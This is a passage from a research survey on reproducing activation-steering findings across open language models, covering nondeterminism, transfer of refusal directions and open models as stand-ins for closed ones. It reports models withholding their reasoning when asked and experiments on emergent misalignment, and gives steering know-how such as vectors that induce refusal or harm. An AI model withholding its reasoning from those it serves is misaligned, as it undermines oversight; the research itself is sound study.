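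The team rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, generation took 42 seconds with the new operations and 26 without them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another engine for running models, added the same option by building on this work. But the fix works only if the set-up stays the same, because a different processor or version of PyTorch can still produce different numbers.

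These differences matter little for a misbehaviour rate measured over a thousand answers, where they mostly act like a little extra random sampling, but much more for a single striking transcript, which a rerun may not reproduce. They can also distort a comparison if a researcher generates the unedited answers in large batches with a fast engine and the edited ones one at a time with a slow engine. Researchers can check for this simply by running the editing code with the strength set to zero. If the output differs from an ordinary run, something other than the edit is changing it. This can happen even when the code only reads activations, as Yu and colleagues found on a small Qwen3 model.

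### Compressed weights, chat templates and hosted copies

Two people who both say they used Llama 3.1 8B may have used different weights, for example if one of them ran a quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one, usually after rescaling small groups of weights. A steering vector from the 16-bit version may still work in the 4-bit version, but it may work best at a different strength. If a replication fails on quantised weights, the cause is unclear until someone also tries it at the original precision.

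They may also have given the model different text. Software automatically puts a chat model's question inside a template, which marks who is speaking and may add a default system prompt or the current date. The researcher usually doesn't see any of this.

Chat templates matter especially for edits because many researchers compute a direction from the last token of the prompt. In a chat model, that token often belongs to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If another researcher leaves out the marker, she reads the activation at the question mark instead and gets a different vector from the same question. Ye and colleagues found that the choice of token can make a large difference to how well steering works.

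Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies. A host could compress the weights, alter the template or update its engine while keeping the model's name. Users would then face a milder form of the versioning problem they have with closed models. Michaelov and colleagues say that hosting services solve this problem, but that seems too generous given what they say elsewhere about quantisation, hardware and software.

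However, a researcher who has the published weights can at least test for this by running a few hundred fixed texts through both copies and comparing the next-token probabilities, if the host provides them. Small differences are normal, for the reasons above, but large ones suggest that the copies aren't equivalent. For a closed model, she has no reference copy.

Published weights can change or disappear. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording where and when a model was downloaded, and keeping a copy to share if the licence allows it.

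### Repeating a run and replicating a finding

Researchers who have the same code and weights can repeat a computation and check whether they get the same numbers. They can also try to replicate the finding by testing whether the conclusion still holds with, say, new prompts or another model. The open-model studies of introspection are attempts at replication, since nobody outside Anthropic could repeat Lindsey's computation.

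Repeating an experiment exactly can reveal bugs and misreported settings, but not mistakes in the experiment's design. For example, the steering directions that Gao and colleagues tested would probably get much the same scores on any computer, but in many of the tests they would still follow the letter A instead of the concept it was supposed to stand for. Narayanan and Kapoor easily repeated part of Chen's experiment, but reached a different conclusion because they also tested composite numbers.

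A replication doesn't have to produce the same figure, but judging it requires some idea of how much the figure varies by chance. If a behaviour appears in a share p of n answers, and someone repeats the experiment with n new answers, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a paper reports that steering produced flattery in 20% of 50 answers, and a second team repeats the experiment with another 50. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 8 percentage points, so a second result of 10% wouldn't contradict the paper. With 1,000 answers in each experiment, the standard error is about 1.8 points, and 10% would be a clear failure to replicate. These figures assume that the answers are independent. If a team generates 20 answers to each of 50 questions, answers to the same question will tend to be alike, and the real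 uncertainty will be larger.

Even a large sample covers only the variation that the researchers allowed for. If they generate a thousand answers with one steering vector, they learn little about what a vector computed from different texts would do. Testing that requires recomputing the vector from new texts and checking whether the effect returns.

### What training data, checkpoints and seeds add

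With only a model's weights, a researcher can show that a direction affects the model's behaviour but can't easily learn where the direction came from. Fully open models such as OLMo and Pythia allow three more kinds of test.

She can look for the source in the training data. Suppose she finds a direction in OLMo that makes the model more likely to mention being tested. She could search the training text for exam questions and for discussions of AI evaluations, and see which passages activate the direction most. That would suggest a source without proving it. For a causal test, she could go back to a checkpoint from before the direction appeared and continue training twice, with and without those passages. If the direction appeared only when the passages were included, they probably helped to create it. The second step is expensive, so it is most practical for small models. (Researchers can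 do something similar with any open-weight model if the behaviour comes from their own fine-tuning, as the controls for emergent misalignment did with secure and insecure code.)

A researcher who has checkpoints from a model's training can find the stage at which a direction begins to work. Researchers used checkpoints in this way to trace OLMo 3.1's ability to detect injected concepts to preference training. Without them, they would have known only that the finished model could detect injected concepts and the base model couldn't.

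The random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it reads its training text. If developers train several models that differ only in their seeds, researchers can test whether a direction is a regular result of that training or an accident of one run. Each run develops its own axes, so researchers have to recompute the direction in every model and compare the effects of the edits rather than the vectors. Drake and Eberstadt could compare the vectors directly, using cosines, because their training runs all started from the same model and differed only in fine-tuning.

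Michaelov and colleagues note that repeated training runs allow stronger conclusions, and cite a set of fifty runs of Pythia models, which are small. Developers rarely train a large model more than once for comparison, so most published directions come from a single run. A paper may describe a direction as a property of Llama or Qwen when another seed would have produced a different result.

In *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), Ai2 argues that researchers need a model's data, code, checkpoints and training process to reproduce results and assess claims about safety. It also asks for continued access to open models as the United States shapes its AI policy. Ai2 develops OLMo, so it has a direct interest in the case for full openness.

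Ai2 supports the argument with studies by outside researchers. One group used the training data and checkpoints of OLMo 3 to show that reworded benchmark questions in the training text can make models appear to improve more than they have. Another compared a model's stated knowledge cutoff with the information it relies on. Ai2 says that a fully open model was essential for each study. That is convincing for a study that has to search the training text for copies of test questions, but Ai2 chose the examples and doesn't describe any of them as an activation edit. Much of the work on edits, including the study of how Gemma detects injected concepts, needed only the weights and tools that others had trained on them.

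### What a paper has to publish

Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist that asks whether a paper makes general claims about a model, whether others can get the identical system, and whether enough is known about it to support the claims. For an open-weight model, they want at least a link and the date of access. Someone who wants to repeat an activation edit needs a good deal more:

| Item | Details to publish |
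|---|---|
| Weights | Source, exact revision, download date and numerical precision |
| Software and hardware | Code, library versions, processor type and batch size |
| Prompts | The full text the model received, including the template and any system prompt |
| Direction | The vector itself, and the texts, layer and token position used to compute it |
| Edit | The formula, the layer, the place within the layer, and the tokens edited |
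| Scaling | The strength, the vector's length and the typical length of the activations |
| Generation | Temperature, random seed, maximum length and answers per prompt |
| Scoring | The grader's exact version and instructions, the cut-offs, and the treatment of incoherent answers |
| Search and controls | Every setting tried, the rule for choosing among them, and the results for control directions |

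Some of these items need to be spelled out even though they look obvious. "Layer 15", for example, is ambiguous. The widely used Transformers library numbers a model's layers from zero, but its list of recorded activations starts with the embeddings, so entry 15 is the output of layer 14. A researcher who computes a vector from entry 15 and adds it at layer 15 has accidentally moved it by one layer.

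Publishing the vector, which takes up only a few kilobytes, is the simplest way to avoid many of these errors. Other researchers can then test the same vector before computing their own, which helps them tell whether a problem lies in the edit or in the extraction. If a vector makes a model more harmful, there may be good reason to share it only on request.

A study of an open model can still be hard to reproduce if a closed model grades the answers, because companies update and retire closed models. An and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge reading level, and Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired in June 2026, to grade the introspection answers. A team that repeats either method now will have to use a different grader, and won't know whether a changed score comes from the model or from the grader. If the original paper includes all the raw answers, the team can check by scoring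 the old and new answers with the same grader.

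## Do findings hold in other and larger open models?

An edit that works reliably on one model may do nothing on another of the same size. Most steering methods first appeared in papers that tested a handful of models, so their success rates are weak evidence about untested models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods on up to 36 open models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and a third on ten models.

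### Methods that worked on a few models

The two most widely tested methods, task vectors and function vectors, are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with an edit. Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", a model can use the examples to produce "short". To use a task vector, a researcher takes the activation at one layer after the model has processed such examples and patches it into a prompt that contains only "tall:". To use a function vector, she identifies the attention heads that contribute most to the task, sums their average outputs, and adds the result to the residual stream.

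Da Silva's team used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They divided each model's accuracy with the edit by its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of all combinations of model and task in which this ratio passed a certain level:

| Edit | Above 50% | Above 90% | Above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
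| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are best cases, because the team kept the score from the best layer for each combination. Even so, a function vector with the usual settings came close to replacing the examples only one time in five.

The original paper on function vectors assumed that a few attention heads carry a task. But in Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, roughly a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. The team looked for a pattern in the models' architectures that would predict such differences and found none.

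The third method, DoLa, changes only the output scores. It compares an earlier layer's prediction with the final one and favours tokens whose probability has risen most in between. Its inventors had reported better factual accuracy in the first Llama family. With the best settings, DoLa raised Llama 1 7B from 26% to 32% on one version of TruthfulQA, and Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. It didn't help any of the other eight models and made three of them worse. DoLa relies on the right answer becoming gradually more likely, relative to the wrong ones, from layer to layer. In the models that Da Silva's team examined, right and wrong answers became more likely at the same layer, so comparing the final prediction with an earlier one did little to separate them.

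None of these methods adds a difference of means to the activations, so their failure rates don't apply directly to the experiments on flattery or harmful personas. The AxBench benchmark is more comparable to those experiments.

### Steering compared with a written instruction

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. A second model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

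score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that gets 2, 2 and 1 points in the three categories scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero in any category scores zero. So if a vector makes the model write about the bridge without answering the question, the answer scores zero.

The next table averages the steering scores over the two layers of each model. The last column shows how well each method detected the concept in a text, measured by AUC averaged over both models (0.5 is chance).

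| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both purposes | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting steered best, and it improved much more in the larger model than difference of means, which did not change. Difference of means and linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the weaker ones for steering. The gap between reading a property and changing it therefore appears again, this time across hundreds of concepts.

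Researchers who edit activations to learn how a model works don't need steering to outperform prompting, but the low scores still matter to them. With every steering method, the model followed the instruction less well as the strength increased, so many of these directions had little effect at strengths that left the model able to do its task. If an effect appears only at very high strength, it may come from a damaged model.

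### What later work changed

Several later papers show that AxBench's low scores came partly from the vectors and labels it used. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), much of the same group, trained vectors on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. Their method, RePS, adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other, and ablating it does the reverse. At one layer of the 2-billion-parameter model, such a vector scored 0.76, above prompting at 0.70. Prompting scored higher at the other layer and in every larger model.

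Sparse autoencoders also did better in a second attempt. AxBench had relied on a language model's descriptions of each feature, many of which were shallow or wrong. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead used the tags people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others. On Gemma 2 9B, features with labels from several of the sites steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA models, but less well than a prompt. When Jørgensen and Hansen drew 100 features at random and kept the automatic labels, the score was roughly as low as before.

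They also kept only the 50 best feature-label matches from each site. Their result therefore shows what well-labelled features can do, but a researcher who needs a feature for a particular trait may not find a good one. The tags were also simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting also did better with them.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, added the steering vector at only a few tokens of the prompt, so that it affected the answer only through the key-value cache, as in Vogel's introspection experiment. When they also trained the vector's strength together with its direction, their vectors did better on AxBench than vectors that act on every token.

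Poor texts can produce an unreliable direction whatever the method. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Braun and colleagues as showing that a steering vector's reliability depends on how coherently its training data represents the behaviour. Simple geometry makes this plausible. Suppose half of a researcher's text pairs differ in saying "please" and the other half in softening criticism, and the two differences are at right angles. Their average has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it fits neither kind of politeness well. If the pairs partly contradict each other, the average is even shorter and noise makes up more of it. So a direction may fail in a new model because of its texts, and the same texts may represent a behaviour more coherently in one model than in another.

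### Carrying a direction into another model

Earlier studies computed a new direction for each model. Armstrong's team asked whether a direction from one model still works after a simple translation into another model's activation space. If it does, that would suggest that the two models organise the property in a similar way.

Their main example was refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction strongly influences refusals in many chat models, although later work suggests that refusal in broader settings can involve several directions. The team tested whether adding the direction made a model refuse harmless requests, such as naming three jobs related to computer programming. The test is convenient because models rarely refuse such requests otherwise.

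The study used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model can be the source of a direction for the other ten, which gives 110 ordered pairs. For refusal there were 100 pairs, because Mistral 7B could only be a source. It rarely refused anything, and its own direction had little effect.

To translate between two models, the team gave both the same prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token, usually halfway through the layers. They scaled every activation to length 1. If X holds the source model's activations, one row per prompt, and Y holds the target's, both with their averages subtracted, then the map is

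W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

This is ridge regression again, with λ as the penalty on large weights, but it predicts a whole activation instead of a birth year. The team chose λ by leaving out one prompt at a time and checking how well the map predicted that prompt's activation. They fitted the map without using labels for which prompts were harmful.

The refusal direction in the source is a difference of means, δ, between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The carried direction is essentially δW. The team scaled it to the same length as the direction they had computed in the target itself, added each of them in separate runs, and compared the results using

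recovery = (effect of carried direction − effect of no edit) / (effect of own direction − effect of no edit)

For example, if a model refuses 2% of harmless requests without an edit, 82% with its own direction and 42% with the carried direction, recovery is 40 of 80 percentage points, or 50%.

The team applied the same procedure to a "correctness" direction, which picks the right option in a multiple-choice question by reading the activations and doesn't edit anything. For this direction, the effect in the formula is the model's accuracy. The table gives average recovery:

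| Direction and prompts behind the map | Refusal | TruthfulQA answers | ARC answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried, 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 16% |
| Carried, the same plus prompts from the task | 102% | 98% | 88% |
| Carried, the same plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 82% | 73% |
| Carried, only school mathematics problems | 2% | 15% | −66% |
| Random source direction, ordinary questions | 0% | −3% | −149% |
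| Random direction in the target | 1% | −6% | −150% |

A negative figure means that the answers chosen using the direction were worse than those the model chose without it. The 54% is an average over very different targets, with a 95% interval of 37% to 70%. The 95% interval for the 102% is 99% to 106%.

Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions raised the recovery of refusal to 102%. Across 500 runs with different draws of these requests, 97% recovered at least 80% of the effect, and the weakest recovered 44%. The models' families and sizes hardly mattered once the map was fitted on such prompts. A direction from Llama 3.2 1B recovered 101% of the effect in Llama 3.1 70B, and one from the 70B model recovered 96% in the 1B model.

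### What the map has seen

A linear map can transfer a direction only if the activations from its training prompts vary along that direction. Ridge regression keeps a fraction s / (s + λ) of anything that lies along a principal axis of the source activations, where s is the sum of their squared values along that axis. With λ = 1, it keeps 91% when s is 10 and 9% when s is 0.1. Mathematics problems hardly differ in how harmful they are, so a map fitted on them loses nearly all of the refusal direction.

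The team turned this into a coverage score c. It is the length of the direction after this shrinking, divided by its length before. If the two models correspond linearly, then the angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. Ordinary questions gave a coverage of 0.88 for refusal, and the added requests raised it to 0.995. In the best case, where κ = 1, the largest possible angle falls from about 28° to 6°. In the experiments, runs with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. But the score couldn't predict which pairs of models would work best with a given map.

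The format of the text used to fit the map matters as much as its subject. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, a set of school science questions, yet the map recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC. The map was fitted on questions alone, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer.

Much of the rise to 102% can be explained without assuming that the models share a mechanism for refusing. If the prompts used to fit the map include harmful and harmless requests, and the source model's activations separate the two kinds, ordinary regression without a penalty reproduces the target's average activation for each kind exactly. The map then turns the difference between the source's averages into the difference between the target's, whatever else the models have in common. So the 102% shows only that each source separates harmful from harmless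 requests in a way that holds up on new ones. The 54% is more informative about similarity, because that map was fitted only on ordinary questions.

Armstrong and colleagues also show that carrying the refusal direction from the source model to the target saves no work. A direction computed in the target from the same 16 requests of each kind recovered 97%, compared with 103% for the carried one. Carrying the correctness direction does help, because it brings over information about which answers were right. With 200 unlabelled ARC questions, the carried direction recovered 88% of the gain, while the best direction the team could get from the target without labels did worse than using no direction.

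The controls are missing one test, the closest comparison for the 102%. The team passed random source directions through the map built from ordinary questions, but not through the map built from both ordinary questions and harmful requests. They would probably have failed there too, because a random direction overlaps very little with any particular one.

### A transfer that failed its controls

Syed got a very different result with the same kind of map. In the emergent misalignment experiment described earlier, Syed carried directions between the four models, which gave 12 ordered pairs. In six pairs, the carried direction reduced the number of answers with stray code by 13 to 46 out of 115. But in all six, a random direction of the same length produced at least half that reduction. Syed concludes that the carried directions affect behaviour without targeting misalignment.

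Differences in how the maps were fitted could explain part of the disagreement. Syed fitted each map on 115 prompts with a fixed penalty of 1, whereas Armstrong's team used thousands of prompts and chose the penalty separately for each map. Syed also took the direction from the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original on the same prompts, rather than between two kinds of prompt. Prompts on different subjects needn't vary much along that direction.

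The length of the edits probably mattered too. Random vectors hardly changed anything when Syed steered the fine-tuned Qwen with its own direction and matched their length to it, but when the direction came from Gemma, random vectors of equal length worked nearly as well as Gemma's. The model and layer were the same in both cases, so the edit with Gemma's direction was presumably much larger, enough for any direction to disrupt the output. Armstrong's team avoided this by giving the direction from the other model, the target model's own direction and the random ones the same length.

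The behaviour Syed tested was also easier for random vectors to produce. Almost any disturbance might stop a model from inserting code where it doesn't belong, but few will make it politely decline to name three jobs. The location of Syed's edit also made accidental success more likely. Syed edited only the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. No later block reads that activation, so the edit could directly affect only the first token of the answer. If the model was about to begin with code, any edit that changed its first word might have led it to write ordinary prose instead.

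The two studies are therefore compatible. A carried direction can work as well as the target model's own when the map covers the property and the test is hard to pass by accident. Neither study shows that a direction created by fine-tuning one model, such as one for misalignment, has a counterpart in another. Testing that would require applying Armstrong's map, lengths and controls to Syed's models.

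### The same effect at a different depth

"The finding holds in another model" can mean several things. Both models may have a direction that produces the behaviour, the direction may work at a similar depth, or it may appear at a similar stage of training. Armstrong's team computed a refusal direction in each model at three depths and recorded the highest rate at which it made that model refuse harmless requests, over five strengths:

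| Model | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 88% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 63% |

All seven models have a direction that works, but the depth at which it works varies. The effect appears halfway through Qwen2.5 7B, but testing only at that depth would miss it in the 72-billion-parameter version. Testing only at three-quarters depth would miss it in Llama 3.1 8B. A failed replication in a new model therefore means little until the researcher has searched its layers. Searching also makes a lucky success more likely, so the control directions need the same search.

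Findings about when an ability appears in training may carry over better between models in some cases. Gemma's base model and OLMo before its preference training, which come from different developers, both lacked the ability to detect an injected concept. In Armstrong's experiments, however, directions for sentiment and for correct answers on TruthfulQA carried over between four base models and the chat models at 93% to 101% of full strength, so assistant training can't have created them from nothing.

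### Does size make a model easier to steer?

The evidence so far doesn't show a single trend with model size, and most of the detailed work on edits uses models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A steady trend would help relate those results to larger models. For example, if steering became more reliable with size, results from small models would give a conservative estimate of what is possible in larger ones.

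The most encouraging results are for task vectors, which worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters that Da Silva and colleagues tested, but often failed in smaller ones. Function vectors showed no such pattern in the same study, although both methods are meant to capture the same thing.

The RePS vectors provide a comparison over four sizes. The last column divides the vector's score by the score for prompting:

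| Model | Prompting | Trained vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 108% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.07 | 0.62 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.49 | 1.23 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.55 | 1.27 | 82% |

The vectors score higher in larger models, but much of the rise may reflect better writing rather than greater steerability. The two largest models also belong to a newer family, wrote answers up to six times as long, and were tested on a different and smaller set of concepts. Prompting was tested under the same conditions, so the ratio between the vectors' scores and prompting's is the fairer measure. That ratio hardly changes between 9 and 27 billion parameters if we use the better layer of the 9-billion model.

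The comparison changes when a user asks the model to ignore its instructions. Wu and colleagues tested this in Gemma models with rules about what to leave out of answers, given either as a written instruction or as a vector with a negative strength. The score for written rules fell from 0.56 in the 9-billion-parameter model to 0.28 in the 27-billion one, probably because a model that is better at following instructions also follows the user's request to drop the rule. The score for vectors fell less, from 0.95 at the better of two layers to 0.73. The advantage of vectors over written rules may therefore grow with model size, even if steering itself doesn't get easier.

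Some properties may be easier to read from activations in larger models. In Qwen2.5 72B, choosing ARC answers by the correctness direction gave the right answer 93% of the time, compared with 58% when choosing by the probability the model assigned to each answer. In Llama 3.2 1B, the direction did slightly worse than the probabilities, at 34% against 37%. A small model may encode too little science knowledge for a useful direction to exist, so a failure at that size is poor evidence about large models.

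The right strength doesn't carry over between sizes either. A vector of length 1 in a space of n dimensions has entries of about 1/√n, so the strength has to grow with √n to shift each entry of an activation by the same amount in a wider model. It doubles between 2,048 and 8,192 dimensions. Bao and colleagues apply this rule in training by starting the strength at a multiple of √n. The rule depends on the individual entries of an activation staying about the same size as models get wider.

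Measuring strength as a share of the typical activation length should remove this effect, but large differences remain. Armstrong's team looked for the smallest of five strengths at which a model's own refusal direction made it refuse at least half of the harmless requests. In Gemma 2, this was 0.4 times the typical length in the 2- and 9-billion models and 0.1 in the 27-billion one, so the largest model was the easiest to steer. Qwen2.5 became harder to steer with size, as the strength needed rose from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8. The comparison is imperfect because the largest Qwen model ran with 4-bit weights and needed its edit at a different depth. Families also differ on introspection, where the same background text helped Qwen2.5 72B but misled Llama 3.3 70B.

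Larger models might also recover from an edit partway through an answer, as *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* warns. Many of these tests generate too little text to detect that. AxBench stopped its answers after 128 tokens, and Armstrong's team generated only 48 when they tested for added refusals. A model that first refused a harmless request, then answered it in the next paragraph, would count as fully steered. To find out whether recovery is more common in larger models, researchers would have to keep the edit active throughout long answers and score the beginning and end separately.

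## What can an open model tell us about a closed one?

Suppose a researcher finds a direction for flattery in Llama and wants to know whether Claude flatters people for the same reason. She can test the direction's counterpart in other open models, but not in Claude, because outsiders don't have access to its activations. Any conclusion about Claude depends on Llama being a good surrogate, meaning an open model that stands in for a closed one.

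Researchers rarely measure how well an open model stands in for a closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tried to in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study done at Meta. Their main comparisons use measurements that some closed models still allow, though they also examined the internals of five open models. They deleted parts of the input text rather than editing activations, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether an edit's effect would carry over from an open model to a closed one.

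### Comparing models through two probabilities

The team worked mainly with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they took the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the first token of the answer and computed the log-odds:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u(true) − u(false))

Here z is the model's final activation after rescaling, and u(w) is the column of the output matrix for token w. Softmax divides by the same sum for both tokens, so the sum cancels in the subtraction. The two probabilities therefore show how far the activation extends along one direction, even if nobody outside the company can see the activation.

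The team then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in ℓ as that sentence's attribution. If the log-odds fall from 4 to 1 when a sentence is deleted, its attribution is 3. They did this for 27,516 pieces of text in 3,270 prompts.

They ran Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 models themselves, and reached six others through hosting services: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. Since the Llama weights are public, only three of the eleven models were closed. The Claude and GPT-5 families are missing because they don't give users log-probabilities. So nobody outside Anthropic could use this method to check a surrogate for the Claude models from the introspection and evaluation-awareness experiments.

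### Agreement on answers and on evidence

For each pair of models, the team computed r², the square of the correlation, once for the log-odds and once for the attributions. It is 1 if one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly after rescaling, and 0 if they have no linear relation. These are the medians over the 55 pairs:

| BoolQ questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on attributions |
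|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models got it right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models got it right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The top row suggests that models agree on the answer much more than on which sentences support it. But the gap is much smaller among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses if we keep only those that both models got right.

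Suppose, for example, that two models give true statements log-odds of around 5 and false ones around −5, in equal numbers, and that all other variation is independent between the models, with a standard deviation of 2. The overall correlation is 25 / (25 + 4), or 0.86, so r² is 0.74, but the correlation within either group is zero. The high overall figure shows only that both models can tell true from false. Correlations between attributions aren't inflated in this way, because the offset of 5 or −5 cancels when we subtract the log-odds without a sentence from the log-odds with it.

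So the comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 is less striking than it looks. The attribution figure matters more by itself, and it is moderate. Chlenski and colleagues estimated a floor and a ceiling for it. For the floor, they shuffled one model's attributions among pieces of text with the same role in the prompt, the same position and the same answers from both models. This left an r² of 0.175, mainly because deleting the question moves every model away from its answer. The ceiling, set by random variation between runs, was at least 0.913. For sentences in the passage alone, the median was 0.404 and shuffling left only 0.017, so the models agree to some extent on which evidence matters.

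They agree much less on individual words. When the team deleted single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.168. Noise can't explain this, because the drop was just as large between the models the team ran itself, whose results were exactly repeatable. A surrogate may therefore identify the right sentence in a passage but be a poor guide to which words matter.

BoolQ was also a fairly favourable test. On WinoGrande, where a model has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to, the medians were only 0.224 for answers and 0.152 for attributions.

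### Internal measurements can agree for the wrong reason

In the five models they ran themselves, the team also recorded attention patterns and how the final activation changed after each deletion. Average attention correlated strongly between models, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. It explained about 20% of the variation in their size, ignoring sign, partly because the question gets a lot of attention and also has a large effect.

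The distance an activation moved also agreed well, at 0.843. Most of that agreement came from the structure of the prompt, since it was still 0.681 after shuffling among pieces with the same role and position. Agreement was lower for passage sentences, at 0.599. The angle between that movement and the true-or-false direction agreed much less, at 0.201 over all the text.

These results suggest that similar attention patterns are weak evidence that two models work in the same way, because attention barely predicts which text pushes the answer towards "true" or "false". The distance an open model's activation moved was more useful. For passage sentences, it explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, including those of the hosted models.

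### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

An average over thousands of questions may hide some on which the surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such questions using Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage, a ranking that requires no access to GPT-4o. The most influential sentence was the same for both models on 82% of the questions in the top third and 47% of the rest.

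In the top third, random guessing would have matched 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would have matched 63%. Qwen therefore does better than simple word matching, but by less than the 82% alone suggests. The other two closed models showed a similar pattern, matching 76% and 83% of the time in the top third and 43% and 46% on the rest.

Qwen didn't match the most influential sentence more often on questions where it was more confident. This was true for all six hosted models. A model can be confident in an answer without relying on any one sentence.

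Qwen answered "true" to between 82% and 86% of the questions in the top third. A passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, but "false" is often right because of something the passage never mentions, and deleting a sentence can't show that something is missing. On questions that Qwen answered "false", the top third's advantage was much smaller.

The results for mistakes matter most for safety research, because researchers often want to explain a closed model's misbehaviour. When a hosted model gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the same one, the two models matched on 66 to 80% of the top-third questions. When Qwen got the question right, they matched on only 40 to 49%, no better than on the rest. An open model that doesn't misbehave in the same way as a closed one is therefore probably a poor place to look for an explanation of the closed model's behaviour.

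### From deleted sentences to edited activations

Two models can depend on the same sentence but process it in different layers and along unrelated directions, so close agreement between their attributions wouldn't show that an edit has the same effect in both.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret, but it does count against a simple linear match between the two models. Suppose a matrix A turned the open model's final activations into the closed model's, and also matched up their directions for "true" and "false". Each log-odds and each attribution in the closed model would then be a fixed multiple of its counterpart in the open model, giving an r² of 1. The measured values rule out such a close match for this task at the last layer, but not a looser match or a shared direction in the middle layers, where most researchers edit.

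A direction can carry over between models despite moderate agreement of this kind. Armstrong and colleagues moved refusal directions between open models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that they worked about as well as the target models' own. Both of these models are also in the Meta comparison. But the method needs recorded activations from both models, so outsiders can't use it to move a direction from Qwen into GPT-4o.

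Chlenski and colleagues suggest extending their work to activation patching and steering vectors. Outsiders could make such comparisons only between open models. Comparing an open model with GPT-4o would require OpenAI to run the GPT-4o half of the experiment.

### Behaviour in six models, mechanism in one

A common way around the access problem is to compare how closed and open models behave, then look for the mechanism in an open one. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, compared six models on 300 pairs of prompts, each with a plain version and one that put pressure on the model. The paper calls this pressure "steering", but it consists only of text in the prompt. Some prompts pressed for a message with an unkind premise, some asked the model to reveal its reasoning, and others told it to leave moral concerns out. The models labelled one another's answers without being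 told who had written them. These are three of the results, each out of 100 prompts:

| Model | Asked for clarification, without pressure | Answered but withheld its reasoning when asked for it | Resisted an instruction to leave out moral concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 99 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2 | 0 | 0 |
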